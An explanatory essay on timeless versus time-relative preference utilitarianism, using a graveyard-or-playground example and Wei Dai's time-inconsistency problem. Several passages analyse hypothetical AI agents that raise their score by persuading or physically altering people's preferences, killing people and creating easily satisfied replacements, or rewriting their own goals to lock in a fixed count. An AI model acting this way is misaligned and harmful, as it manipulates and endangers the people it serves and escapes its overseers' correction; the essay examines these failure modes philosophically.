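# Time-relative and timeless utility: whether to maximise by the preferences of the people alive now

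## The question and the terms it needs

Preference utilitarianism is the view that an agent should choose the act whose consequences best satisfy people's preferences, with everyone's preferences added together. To apply it, the agent must decide whose preferences count, and at what time. This is difficult because people die and leave wishes behind, others are born who could not have been consulted, and those who live through the whole period often change their minds. A town council deciding how to use a piece of land for the next hundred years faces this problem, as does the trustee of an old charity.

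Timeless utility counts everyone who ever lives, while time-relative utility counts only the people alive at the moment of choice, with the preferences they have then. Maximising one can require a different act from maximising the other. To see when this happens, we need a fairly exact idea of what we are adding up.

### Utility as a measure of preference

Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that economists define utility as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. The function gives one outcome a higher number than another if and only if she prefers it. If she prefers the seaside to the mountains, her preference is the reason the seaside has greater utility, not a result of it.

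A ranking alone doesn't show how much more she prefers one thing to another, so it provides no quantities to add. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, gets this information from her preferences between gambles. Suppose she ranks a holiday at the seaside above one in the mountains and both above staying at home, and is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a coin toss between the seaside and home. Then the mountains lie halfway between the other two in utility. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 would represent this, and so would 120, 110 and 100. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are the same on every such scale. For example, the difference between seaside and home is always twice the difference between mountains and home.

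Broome warns that economists also use "utility" to mean a person's good or wellbeing. This differs from utility as a measure of preference, because the theory of gambles does not guarantee that its numbers are proportional to how well off someone is. A person who is averse to risk may reasonably prefer one hour of some good thing for certain to an even chance of two hours or none, even if two hours would be exactly twice as good for her. In what follows, utility measures preference, and whether satisfying a preference also benefits the person who holds it is a separate question.

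Adding preferences across people also assumes that their strengths can be compared, so that a 3 for one person is as strong as a 3 for another. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) describes a teacher who would like to cycle to the office, while two students waiting there would rather the teacher came quickly by car. The teacher's preference for cycling has strength 4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths 3 and 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 is less than zero, the teacher should drive, although neither student cares as much as the teacher does. Rabinowicz calls the assumption that strengths can be compared in this way "a highly contentious claim" but grants it for the sake of argument, as did the British philosopher R. M. Hare, whose *Moral Thinking* (1981) is the classic defence of preference utilitarianism. All the rules compared below need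 this assumption, so doubts about it do not favour one of them over another.

### Satisfaction without the feeling

Philosophers who write about preferences mostly use "satisfied" in a logician's sense, rather than the everyday sense of "contented". A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person knows or feels anything. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, sets out the simplest theory of this kind, in which a desire is satisfied if someone desires that something be the case and it is the case, even if no feeling of satisfaction follows. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, describes this standard view as "purely semantic". The satisfaction of a desire, like the truth of a sentence, depends on how things are and not on whether anyone knows.

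This sense is a good place to start because many preferences are for things other than one's own experiences. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives the example of a father who wants his daughters to be happy, whether or not he will ever know that they are. If someone wants the rhinoceros to survive, the death of the last one frustrates that preference even if that person never hears of it. Rønnow-Rasmussen also points out that if the pleasure of seeing a preference fulfilled is all that has value, it is hard to see why pleasure from other sources should not count as well, and anyone who counts those other pleasures is no longer a pure preference utilitarian.

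Heathwood ends up closer to the felt sense. On the theory he prefers, a person's life goes well to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants. Part of the motivation is a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without your knowing. It seems odd to say that your own life went better that day. This is a difficulty for a theory of what makes a life good for the person living it, but less clearly for the claim that your wish came true, which it plainly did. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, distinguishes two questions about benefit: whether someone must know that a desire is satisfied in order to benefit, and when the benefit occurs.

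The choice between senses of "satisfaction" matters most for the dead. If satisfaction were a feeling, nothing done after someone's death could satisfy or frustrate their preferences, and the dead would be excluded from the sum by definition. In the logician's sense, a person's wish for a well-kept grave can be satisfied or frustrated long after the person has died. This leaves open whether anyone ought to give the wish weight.

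### When a preference is held, what it is for, and when someone acts on it

Suppose that in January a woman wants her brother to give a speech at her wedding in June, and that in April a friend draws up the programme. She holds the preference in January, its object (the speech) would occur in June, and the friend evaluates the options in April. These three times are easily confused, since "what she wants now" might refer to any of them. By April she may have quarrelled with her brother and no longer want him to speak, in which case her January and April preferences about the June speech conflict.

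The first two times can differ even within a single life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, separates the time at which someone has an attitude from the period of life the attitude is about. A person may have a view of their old age while young, or of their youth while old. Bykvist's examples of when attitudes change are mostly ordinary, such as becoming a parent, moving to a new country, or growing old.

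Hare gave preferences short labels built from these two times. The first word in a label tells when the person has the preference, and the last word tells when its object would occur. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, illustrates them with a smoker:

- Now-for-now: at this moment he would like to lean back and smoke a cigarette.
- Then-for-then: in an hour or so he will want another one, to smoke at that time.
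- Now-for-then: he wants now that, when the hour is up, he will have the willpower to resist.

The second and third preferences conflict, and Hare dealt with such cases through what he called a requirement of prudence. A prudent person should now have an overriding preference for satisfying his now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. So the smoker's present resolution does not itself count against the later craving, though other later preferences, such as a wish at sixty to breathe easily, may well outweigh the craving. Hare proposed the requirement as a simplifying assumption and thought that his theory could do without it. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that it can easily look ad hoc.

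A now-for-then preference may be about the future or the past. A patient may want the doctor to tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment, and a gambler may wish not to have spent all that money on the lottery yesterday. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, calls a desire future-directed when its object is later than the desire itself, and defines past-directed and present-directed desires in the same way. A dying person's wish to be buried in a certain place is a future-directed now-for-then preference.

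A past preference is one that its holder no longer has, because they have changed or died, but whose object is still in the present or the future. Last Tuesday's wish for coffee last Tuesday doesn't count, because its object is in the past and no agent today can do anything about it. The January wish for a speech in June is a past preference in April if the woman has since dropped it, and the friend with the programme could still fulfil it.

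### Which people, and which of their preferences

A natural instruction to an agent is to serve people as they currently are. This determines both whose preferences count and which of a person's preferences, as they change over time, should represent that person.

Heathwood discusses a case that isolates the question about preferences and illustrates a problem raised by the philosopher Richard Brandt. A man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll played on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the day, his taste changes and he wants easy listening instead. Nobody doubts that he counts, so the only question is whether his years of wanting rock and roll should weigh against his week of wanting easy listening. The question about people arises if two sisters agreed all their lives that the family orchard should never be sold, and one of them has died. Neither changed her mind, but it is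 unclear whether the dead sister's preference still counts.

The answers to the two questions can be combined in any way. An agent could count only living people and still give some weight to what they used to want, or could count everyone who ever lives but consider only each person's final preferences. An argument about one question therefore does not settle the other. Someone persuaded that a living man's abandoned wish for rock and roll should count for nothing has not yet been given a reason to ignore the dead sister's wishes, since she never abandoned them.

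### The three rules

In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) gave three formulas as candidate goals for an artificial agent, and they apply equally well to a human. Let w be a world-history, a complete course of events, past and future. Let uᵢ(w) be the utility of w according to person i, and uᵢ(w, t) its utility according to person i's preferences at time t.

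The timeless rule ranks outcomes by the summed utilities of everyone who exists at any time in the history being evaluated:

U(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over every person i who exists at some time in w.

The time-relative rule ranks outcomes by the summed utilities of the people alive at the moment of choice, with the preferences they have then. The agent updates the list at each new choice:

U′(w) = Σ uᵢ(w, t), summed over every person i alive at t, where t is the time of the choice.

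The fixed-date rule ranks outcomes for ever after by the utilities of the people alive at one chosen date, T₀:

U″(w) = Σ uᵢ(w, T₀), summed over every person i alive at T₀.

Wei Dai's formulas specify only the people. The second time in the brackets is an addition, needed once anyone on the list changes their mind. The timeless formula has no such entry, so anyone who adopts it must find another way to combine the different things a person wants over a lifetime into a single uᵢ(w).

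The rules also differ in what determines the list. Under the timeless rule, the list depends on the history being evaluated, so two options may have different lists if one leads to the birth of people whom the other does not. The arbitrary zero of the utility scale then matters. An option that brings one more person into existence adds her utility to the total, so shifting her scale up by 100 points raises that option by 100 points relative to any option in which she never exists. When the same people are on the list whatever the agent does, such a shift adds the same amount to every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is always the case within a single choice under the time-relative and fixed-date rules, because the choice does not affect who is alive at t or T₀. Those two rules give the same ranking on the date T₀, but can differ afterwards because the time-relative list changes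 as people die, are born or change their minds.

None of the three restricts what the preferences may be about. Utilities are assigned to whole histories, so if a living person wants a forest to be standing in two hundred years, that preference counts fully in the time-relative sum.

### A graveyard or a playground

We can compare the three rules using a small example. From time 1 onwards, a plot of land will be used either as a kept graveyard (K) or as a playground (P). Ana is alive at time 0 and dead by time 1, and she wants her grave kept. Ben is alive at both times and mildly prefers the playground. Cleo is born between the two times, whichever use is chosen, and strongly prefers the playground.

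| Person | Alive at time 0 | Alive at time 1 | Utility of K | Utility of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | yes | yes | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | no | yes | 0 | 9 |

The numbers are on a common scale, and Ben's are the same at both times. Cleo is born under both K and P, so the same people exist at some time under each, and the position of the scale's zero does not affect the comparison. Ana's 10 is her utility for the whole history in which her grave is kept, not for anything she experiences at time 1.

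In Hare's terms, Ana's preference is now-for-then at time 0, and by time 1 it has become a past preference. Ben's is now-for-then at time 0 and now-for-now at time 1. Cleo has no preferences at time 0, so an agent choosing at time 0 can only predict that she will have a then-for-then preference.

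## Counting everyone who ever lives

Under the timeless rule, the graveyard scores 14 (10 from Ana and 4 from Ben) and the playground scores 15 (6 from Ben and 9 from Cleo), so the agent chooses the playground. The scores are the same at time 0 and time 1, because the rule counts Ana even after her death and Cleo even before her birth.

This stability is a large part of the case for the rule. The date of the choice does not appear in the formula, so the passage of time alone cannot reverse a verdict. If a town council in 1950 and another in 2050 both follow the timeless rule and have the same information, they will agree about the best use of the land over the whole period, so the earlier council has no reason to restrict the later one's choices. New information can still change the answer, for example if the council learns that Cleo hates playgrounds, but this corrects an estimate without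 changing the council's aim.

There is also a moral argument. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* for giving great weight to the long-run future, and one of their premises is that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. A preference utilitarian can similarly hold that a person's birth date is no better a reason for ignoring their preferences than their birthplace. This supports counting Cleo more directly than counting Ana, because someone could agree that events matter equally whenever they occur and still deny that the state of a grave matters for Ana's sake once she is dead.

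### Changing people instead of the world

In May 2007 the contributor DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether it wouldn't be "much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe". Wei Dai took up the question in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. A very capable AI agent with the timeless rule as its goal might persuade people to be more satisfied with the world as it is, or kill everyone and create new people who are easier to satisfy.

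The timeless ranking does not shift with the date, but it depends on what people will come to want, which an agent can affect. Suppose the agent can persuade Ben to give the graveyard 12 instead of his initial 4, and that his new preference is the one that counts. Or suppose the agent can arrange for a different child, Dora, to be born in Cleo's place, and Dora will like old graveyards as much as Cleo would have liked the playground.

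| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo or Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the graveyard | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Build the playground | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Persuade Ben, keep the graveyard | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| Dora instead of Cleo, keep the graveyard | 10 | 4 | 9 | 23 |

The graveyard can still win if Ben's old preference also counts. If the new preference gets a share *a* of the weight and the old one gets the rest, the graveyard scores 10 + 4(1 − *a*) + 12*a*, or 14 + 8*a*, which beats the playground's 15 when *a* is more than one eighth. A smaller change in Ben's preference can also be enough. If the agent only reverses his mild preference, so that he gives 6 to the graveyard and 4 to the playground, the graveyard scores 16 when the new preference gets all the weight.

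Counting everyone who ever lives doesn't inherently favour the graveyard either. If the agent could just as easily make Ben value the playground at 15, the playground would score 24, and the agent should do that instead. Once an agent can choose what Ben will want, his original preferences have very little influence on the result.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives an extreme case of this, a "preference adjustment machine". The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they passionately want it to be even. The machine changes nothing outside people's heads, yet it makes total preference satisfaction as high as it can be for the people who exist. If that total is all that matters, everyone ought to plug themselves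 and everyone else into the machine.

Replacing people doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because Dora grows up with convenient tastes. Only one of Dora and Cleo will exist, so it matters where the zero of each scale is set. The table sets it at the outcome each likes less. Killing people is less effective than it looks. If the agent kills Ben, the timeless rule still counts his preferences, including his frustrated preference for staying alive. But the agent can outweigh this by creating enough new people. If Ben's wish to live has a strength of 500, sixty new people who each add 10 to the total are enough.

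niplav (2023) describes a version of the problem without any killing. Suppose that by selecting embryos, or by some advance in child-rearing, we could produce people who very strongly prefer to have been born. A preference utilitarian who counts them seems to have reason to create as many of them as possible, as quickly as possible. They need not be especially happy, since wanting very much to exist is different from enjoying it. niplav adds that the being with the strongest possible preference for existing might look nothing like a human.

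Wei Dai proposed solving this problem by counting only the people alive at the moment of choice, but that has its own difficulties. The literature contains several other solutions that keep the timeless rule.

### Preferences against being changed

In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a reader called Kutta pointed out that people generally do not want anyone to adjust their preferences to fit the world. If so, adjusting them frustrates a preference, which counts against doing it.

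Persuading Ben beats building the playground by 7 points. If Ben has a preference stronger than 7 against anyone tampering with what he wants, and this preference counts in full, the agent should leave him alone. But an agent that could make Ben value the graveyard at 100 would gain 95 points, so Ben's objection would have to be stronger than 95. If the agent can produce preferences of any strength, no finite objection is certain to be enough.

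The result also depends on whether Ben still objects after the agent has persuaded him. Suppose he doesn't. If only his final preferences count, his earlier objection has no weight. If his preferences before and after count equally, the graveyard scores 18 before we subtract anything for his objection, which counts at half strength. The objection would then need a strength above 6 to protect him.

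Zinke argues that an agent can get around such objections by changing the highest-order preference first and then working downwards. Ben's wish that nobody change his taste in land use is a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about his own preferences. Once the agent has changed that wish, Ben no longer objects to a change in his taste, so on Zinke's account changing it violates nothing.

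This works only if a preference stops counting when its holder drops it. Suppose that on Monday Ben wants nobody to interfere with his tastes for the rest of the year. On Tuesday the agent removes this wish, and on Wednesday it changes his tastes. A timeless rule that gives weight to past preferences can still count Wednesday's change as frustrating what Ben wanted on Monday, so Zinke's procedure does not remove the objection. It may make the objection much weaker, though, if the rule weights preferences by how long they last and Ben holds the old preference for one day and the new one for forty years.

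Zinke also considers a preference that refers to itself, such as Ben's wanting nobody to interfere with this very preference. An agent cannot remove this preference first without violating it. Zinke answers that all the other preferences the agent satisfies can outweigh the one it violates, which seems right on a purely additive rule.

If the protection is too strong, it would keep people from reflecting and changing their minds, which most of us would like them to be able to do. niplav notes that a stable preference seems to come with a further preference for its own continued existence, and an agent that gave these further preferences very great weight would fix people's values in place. niplav doubts that this would be a practical problem with humans, whose preferences are probably not consistent enough for it to arise.

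None of this helps with Dora. Before she exists, she has no preference against the tastes the agent has picked for her, and afterwards she may be quite pleased with them. Other people may object to an agent designing its successors' tastes, but their objections count only as much as any other preference of the same strength.

### Contentment

Hal Finney, another commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, was less worried about persuasion. He thought there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people, so the result would not be a disaster. He also noted a long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it.

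Wei Dai replied that if persuasion had such limits, the agent would modify people physically instead. He also told a story in which the first machine, AI1, is not clever enough to persuade anyone, so it builds a more powerful one, AI2, to advise it. AI2 alters AI1 so that it is perfectly satisfied with the world as it is. Both machines then shut down, leaving humanity exactly as it was before. The story is partly a joke, but it shows that an agent's own preferences, like those of the people it serves, can be satisfied by changing the preferences instead of the world.

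Finney's suggestion has a further difficulty. Someone can be content with a small house and still prefer a larger one. An agent following the timeless rule would have to remove that preference, not just help the owner live cheerfully in the small house.

Still, Finney is right that changing a preference can be a good way to help. Zinke gives two ordinary cases. In one, a teenage girl longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and training won't fix it. Her parents might reasonably encourage an interest in painting or sport instead. In the other, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one of them wants the sea while the other wants the mountains. A friend who helps one of them to prefer the other's choice has helped them both.

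These cases suggest a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have where possible, and change them only where it is not. Zinke calls this a Preference Principle and finds it attractive, but doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If satisfied preferences are the only good, it is unclear why the preferences that came first should have priority. The natural answer appeals to autonomy, or to being the author of one's own preferences, but the theory was supposed to do without these values.

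Dale Dorsey is more optimistic. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, he argues that a preference-based theory need not be neutral between changing the world to satisfy a desire and changing the desire itself. His subject is prudence, or what a person has reason to do for her own sake, including whether she has reason to engineer her own preferences. A student who wants to be a violinist could practise, or she could train herself to want something easier. It is at least coherent to say that her preference gives her a reason to practise but no similar reason to get rid of the preference, even though what is good for her still depends on what she prefers.

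However, this would amend the timeless rule, which compares the totals of whole histories and counts a point gained by altering Ben the same as a point gained by altering the land. Someone who accepts Dorsey's conclusion and wants to apply it to other people must either restrict how an agent may raise the total or change what the total measures.

### Valuing what people prefer

Parfit imagined someone who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once from an ample supply. This hardly seems like much of a gift. Perhaps the mistake is to suppose that satisfying a preference is valuable no matter what the preference is for.

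*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) distinguishes two views of what has value when a preference is satisfied. If people want the rain forest to survive for its own sake, the satisfaction interpretation places the value in their getting what they want. The object interpretation places it in the survival of the forest, which their preference makes valuable. The paper is a dialogue in which Österberg defends the first view and Rabinowicz the second, as McNaughton and Garrard (1996) report in a commentary on it.

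Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish version of his side of the argument, connects the object interpretation with a picture of the moral agent as a participant, who puts herself in other people's places and adopts their preferences as her own. If she adopts Ben's preference for a playground, she wants a playground, and persuading Ben to want a graveyard instead would not get her the playground. A benevolent spectator wishes Ben well without necessarily wanting what he wants, and might be just as happy to see him satisfied with something else.

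Rabinowicz also thinks the object interpretation fits better with how desires work. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity usually wants the understanding itself. She need not also care about having a desire satisfied, and her wish need not depend on her continuing to have it. If we only ever wanted our preferences to be satisfied, we would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction interpretation therefore depends on people caring about forests and physics, yet on this interpretation those things lack the value people see in them.

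To block the incentive to change people, Rabinowicz must also hold that our actual preferences determine the value of things in every possible situation, including those where we would have wanted something else. If we now want the rain forest to survive even in a world where nobody cares about it, its survival would be valuable in that world too.

In the graveyard example, this removes the gain from persuasion. Suppose that in fact nobody persuades Ben. The graveyard is then worth 4 by his actual preferences, even in the imaginary case where he has come to love it. Persuading him and keeping the graveyard is therefore worth 14, less than the playground's 15, because creating a new, satisfied preference adds nothing.

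Suppose instead that the agent does persuade him. His actual preferences then include the new one, and by those preferences the graveyard is worth 22 whether or not he is persuaded. Persuasion still adds no value, but the agent can look back and say that keeping the graveyard was the best choice all along. Rabinowicz accepts that values are relative to actual preferences, and so change if a different world is treated as the actual one. The object interpretation therefore removes one motive for changing people's preferences, but it gives an agent who has already changed them, or plans to, no clear reason to think the result worse.

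The argument here depends mainly on the insistence on actual preferences. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, defends a version of the object interpretation for theories of what makes a person's life go well. He points out that it may agree completely with its rival about how well off each person is. If Ronnie wants to dance and does, both theories can imply that his life goes better by the same amount. They differ over whether the good thing is the dancing or the combination of the dancing and the desire for it. An agent that adds up how well off people are would therefore have the same incentive to change them on either theory.

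McNaughton and Garrard object that fixing value by actual preferences is not utilitarian at all, because utilitarians care about how well the lives of people and animals go. On Rabinowicz's view, a world with no preferences to satisfy could still be valuable, provided that we in this world prefer it to be that way. Van Roojen (1996) adds that the view can require choices that would be bad for the people affected. If they would all want something different from what we actually want, it requires us to bring about what we want, even if none of them would care for it.

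van Roojen suggests versions of the object interpretation that drop the restriction to actual preferences. One of them starts from concern for a person's welfare and holds that the things she desires make up her good. If people had desired differently, different things would have been good for them. This is closer to ordinary utilitarianism, but it seems to bring the original problem back, because an agent could again make the graveyard better by making Ben love it.

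Rabinowicz admits that it is hard to justify favouring actual preferences over merely possible ones. His best answer is to ask why we should care about preferences that nobody has. He suspects that the importance of the distinction between the real and the unreal may be a brute fact. He also has a more practical reason, which is that a moral agent who had to take up every conceivable point of view would have far too many to consider, and they might well neutralise one another.

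### Counting every possible creature

The economist Robin Hanson was willing to go further than the timeless rule and include creatures who never exist. Commenting on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, he described his approach as "dealism", in which a choice that affects many parties is like an implicit deal between them. Such deals range from a dictator imposing the preferences of the moment on everyone to a deal that gives weight to every creature that has ever existed or ever could. Hanson thought that leaving out possible creatures might lead to leaving out future ones, then animals, then people with the wrong values, and finally everyone except oneself and one's friends.

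Merely possible creatures have nothing to trade, so it seems odd to include them in a deal. Wei Dai asked why, if this was about cooperation, Hanson would give weight even to animals, who can offer little in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that a creature gets weight partly for what it can offer and partly because others who have something to offer care about it. This looks more like bargaining than utilitarianism, and Hanson's later essay *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* says that dealism makes no moral claim. Dealism treats policy discussions as attempts by people to get what they want, with advisers who look for options where nobody could get more without someone else getting less.

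If we do take the widest deal as a moral rule and weight all possible creatures equally, there is a simple mathematical objection, which a commenter called RobinZ raised. For every possible utility function u there is an opposite one, −u, which belongs to a possible creature with exactly reversed preferences. For any history w,

u(w) + (−u(w)) = 0.

For each possible creature that wants Ana's grave kept with a strength of 10, another wants it neglected just as strongly. If we pair off all the creatures this way, every history scores zero, so the rule can't rank any history above another.

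Wei Dai agreed, and said he had asked about equal weights to show that Hanson's proposal was incomplete. Unequal weights would avoid the cancellation, but someone would have to choose them. Weighting creatures by how likely they are to exist would again give an agent a reason to produce creatures who are easy to satisfy, because the agent can influence who is likely to exist.

Hanson answered that the cancellation makes the rule "impotent" rather than wrong. It leaves a tie, which the preferences of existing creatures can break. In his view, we should create the creatures that existing ones would prefer, and then satisfy the preferences of those we create. If Ana and Ben would rather have Cleo for a neighbour than Dora, the agent should bring about Cleo's birth and then give weight to her love of playgrounds.

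Hanson's tie-break gives some protection against replacement, because an agent could not fill the town with easily satisfied strangers unless the residents wanted them. But the possible creatures' preferences cancel out, so only existing creatures decide whom to create. The agent also needs to know when a creature has to exist to have a say. The existing people are Ana and Ben at time 0 and Ben and Cleo at time 1, so the answer depends on the date again.

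## Counting only those alive when the choice is made

In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai accepted that the answer might depend on the date and built the date into the rule. Under this time-relative rule, the agent gains no utility by persuading people. Suppose that at time 0 it could persuade Ben to love the graveyard. Ben currently gives the graveyard 4, and the agent uses that 4 even if his view will change later, so the graveyard is worth 14 with or without the persuasion. Under the timeless rule, persuading him added 8 points, which came from a preference he does not have yet.

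Replacing people gains nothing either. Dora isn't alive at time 0, so her liking for old graveyards doesn't count, and neither would the preferences of sixty easily satisfied newcomers. Ben's wish to stay alive counts fully against killing him, and no new person's preferences can outweigh it. Zinke's preference adjustment machine also loses its appeal, because it satisfies the preferences people have after using it, but the agent counts the ones they have before.

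The agent may still change what people want. If Ben wants to learn to enjoy opera, that is a present preference, and the agent has reason to help him. The agent may also change him as a side effect of something else it does, such as building a school or a road, which changes the people who use it. But it has no reason to change him just because his new preferences would be easier to satisfy.

All this holds for a single choice. The trouble starts when the agent has to make a second one.

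### The agent abandons its plan

Suppose the agent makes a plan for the land at time 0 and can revise it at time 1. By then, the list of people has changed.

| Time of choice | People counted | Graveyard (K) | Playground (P) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | Ana and Ben | 14 | 6 | K |
| Time 1 | Ben and Cleo | 4 | 15 | P |

So the agent plans a graveyard and later builds a playground, though nobody has changed their mind. Ana never stopped wanting her grave to be kept, and Ben's mild preference for the playground stayed the same. Either Ana's death or Cleo's birth alone would have reversed the decision. With Ana dead and Cleo never born, Ben would favour the playground by 6 to 4. With all three alive, the playground would win by 15 to 14.

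Choosing this way can leave someone worse off for no benefit when the agent's choices are parts of one project. A taxi driver can take each passenger to a different place without being inconsistent, because the journeys are separate. But suppose that a graveyard needs a wall, that building it would lower Ben's utility by 2 units, and that clearing it away would lower his utility by 1 more. At time 0 the agent builds the wall, because a graveyard with a wall is worth 12 and a playground only 6. At time 1 the agent clears the wall away and builds the playground. Ben is now 3 units worse off than if the agent had planned a playground from the start, and nobody is better off. The total is 3 instead of 6 by the time 0 count, and 12 instead of 15 by the time 1 count.

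New information can justify a change of plan without this inconsistency. To tell the difference, we can ask what the agent at time 0 would want done in each possible event. It would prefer the playground if the plot turned out to flood every winter, making it impossible to keep a grave there, but not if Ana died, because her preference is about what happens after her death.

Economists have a harder time telling the two apart, because they usually see only what people choose. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, discuss an experiment in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did so on the day. People with consistent preferences could produce this pattern, although it looks like weakness of will. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day. The healthy snack is better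 by 5 for those who feel gorged, and the unhealthy snack is better by 1 for everyone else. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better on average, since 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Yet four out of five people who choose it will want to switch on the day, because they will find that they don't feel gorged.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for a wide class of preferences, such data rule out time consistency only if someone who ranks one option above another in advance is certain to reverse the ranking later. The graveyard reversal is certain because the agent knows at time 0 that Ana will die and what Ben and Cleo will want. It therefore learns nothing at time 1 that could explain the switch.

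### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The agent's response to the reversal depends on how it plans. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the story of Ulysses to describe three approaches to planning. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home to Ithaca, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for ever.

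A naive agent assumes it can carry out any sequence of choices, so it starts on the one it likes best now. The agent that built the wall was naive in this sense. Similarly, a naive Ulysses sails towards the sirens unrestrained, intending to sail past them, and never gets home.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and plans around it. Ulysses, for example, has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. In the graveyard example, a sophisticated agent knows at time 0 that it will build the playground at time 1 unless something prevents it. If nothing can, it doesn't build a wall, and the outcome is worth 6 by its time 0 count. If it can prevent the switch, the outcome is worth 14, so it would accept a loss of up to 8 to do so. Suppose it can put a legal covenant on the land that lowers Ben's utility by 3. The graveyard is then worth 11, which is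 still better than 6. By the time 1 count, the covenant replaces a playground worth 15 with a graveyard worth 1, and most of that loss falls on Cleo.

The agent could also control its later choice without a covenant, by arranging for Dora to be born in Cleo's place. Dora's preferences are not counted at time 0, but at time 1 she and Ben will favour the graveyard by 13 to 6, so the agent will keep it. Persuading Ben would also work, if he came to value the graveyard at more than 15. The time-relative rule therefore removes the direct reward for changing people, but a sophisticated agent still has an indirect reason to change them, to ensure that it later does what it wants done now, unless it has an easier way to bind itself.

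A resolute agent carries out the plan it first judged best, even if it would now prefer something else. It would keep the graveyard at time 1 with no covenant. This leaves Ben 3 units better off than keeping it with a covenant, and so is better whether we count Ana and Ben or Ben and Cleo. Thoma discusses an everyday case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Someone wants to watch one television episode in her coffee break and then go back to work, but she knows that after one episode she will want another. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that resoluteness is rational in cases like this because the person does better at every point in time by the preferences she has then.

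Thoma is not convinced, because resoluteness is the best strategy only by the preferences the person has before the first episode. Afterwards her preferences are different, and the best strategy by those lets her watch a second episode. The same is true of the graveyard. At time 1, the agent can see that a covenant would have been a waste, but there is no covenant, so it is free to choose, and the playground beats the graveyard by 15 to 4.

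The agent can't easily treat the plan as an agreement with its earlier self. If we think of the earlier and later stages as two agents, the later one never agreed to anything. Thoma compares the later agent to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, hoping for help in return. It might be nice to help, but the farmer made no bargain. If instead there is one agent who has changed its mind, its new preferences have replaced the old ones.

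Steele and Stefánsson point out that an agent may well care about honouring its commitments, but that this concern should then be among its preferences at the time. Under the time-relative rule, only Ben's and Cleo's preferences count at time 1, so even a promise to Ana would matter only as far as Ben and Cleo wanted the agent to keep it.

### Wei Dai's argument for self-modification

A covenant settles what happens to one plot of land. An agent that can rewrite its own goal could settle everything at once, and Wei Dai argued that it would do so as soon as it thought about the matter. His argument has three premises:

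1. The agent foresees that its later choices will follow a different count from its present one.
2. It can change the count that its later choices will follow.
3. It judges this change, like any other act, by its present count.

The agent will therefore replace the time-relative rule with the fixed-date rule, with T₀ set to the moment of the change. After that, it will always choose what best satisfies the preferences people had at T₀, given what it knows at the time of each choice. If it kept updating its list instead, it would sometimes choose differently, and those choices could be worse by the T₀ count but never better. The agent loses no useful flexibility by making the change, because it can still learn that the plot floods and act on this.

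The premise about foresight is fairly weak, because the agent only needs to expect that the list will change, not to know who will be born or what they will want. Human decision-makers may still lack this foresight or fail to act on it. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito report an experiment on how people deal with their own inconsistency. Most subjects were naive or resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

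A town council has a limited ability to change the later count, because it can write a charter that its successors will find hard to amend, though it cannot rewrite its own goals as a computer program might.

Ana and Ben's utilities are for whole histories, including how later generations make their decisions. If Ben wants each generation to decide for itself, and this preference is stronger than 8, the agent will leave the later choice open. But it will do so because of what Ben wants at time 0. An agent that had frozen its list at time 0 would do the same, so this is not a reason to keep updating the list.

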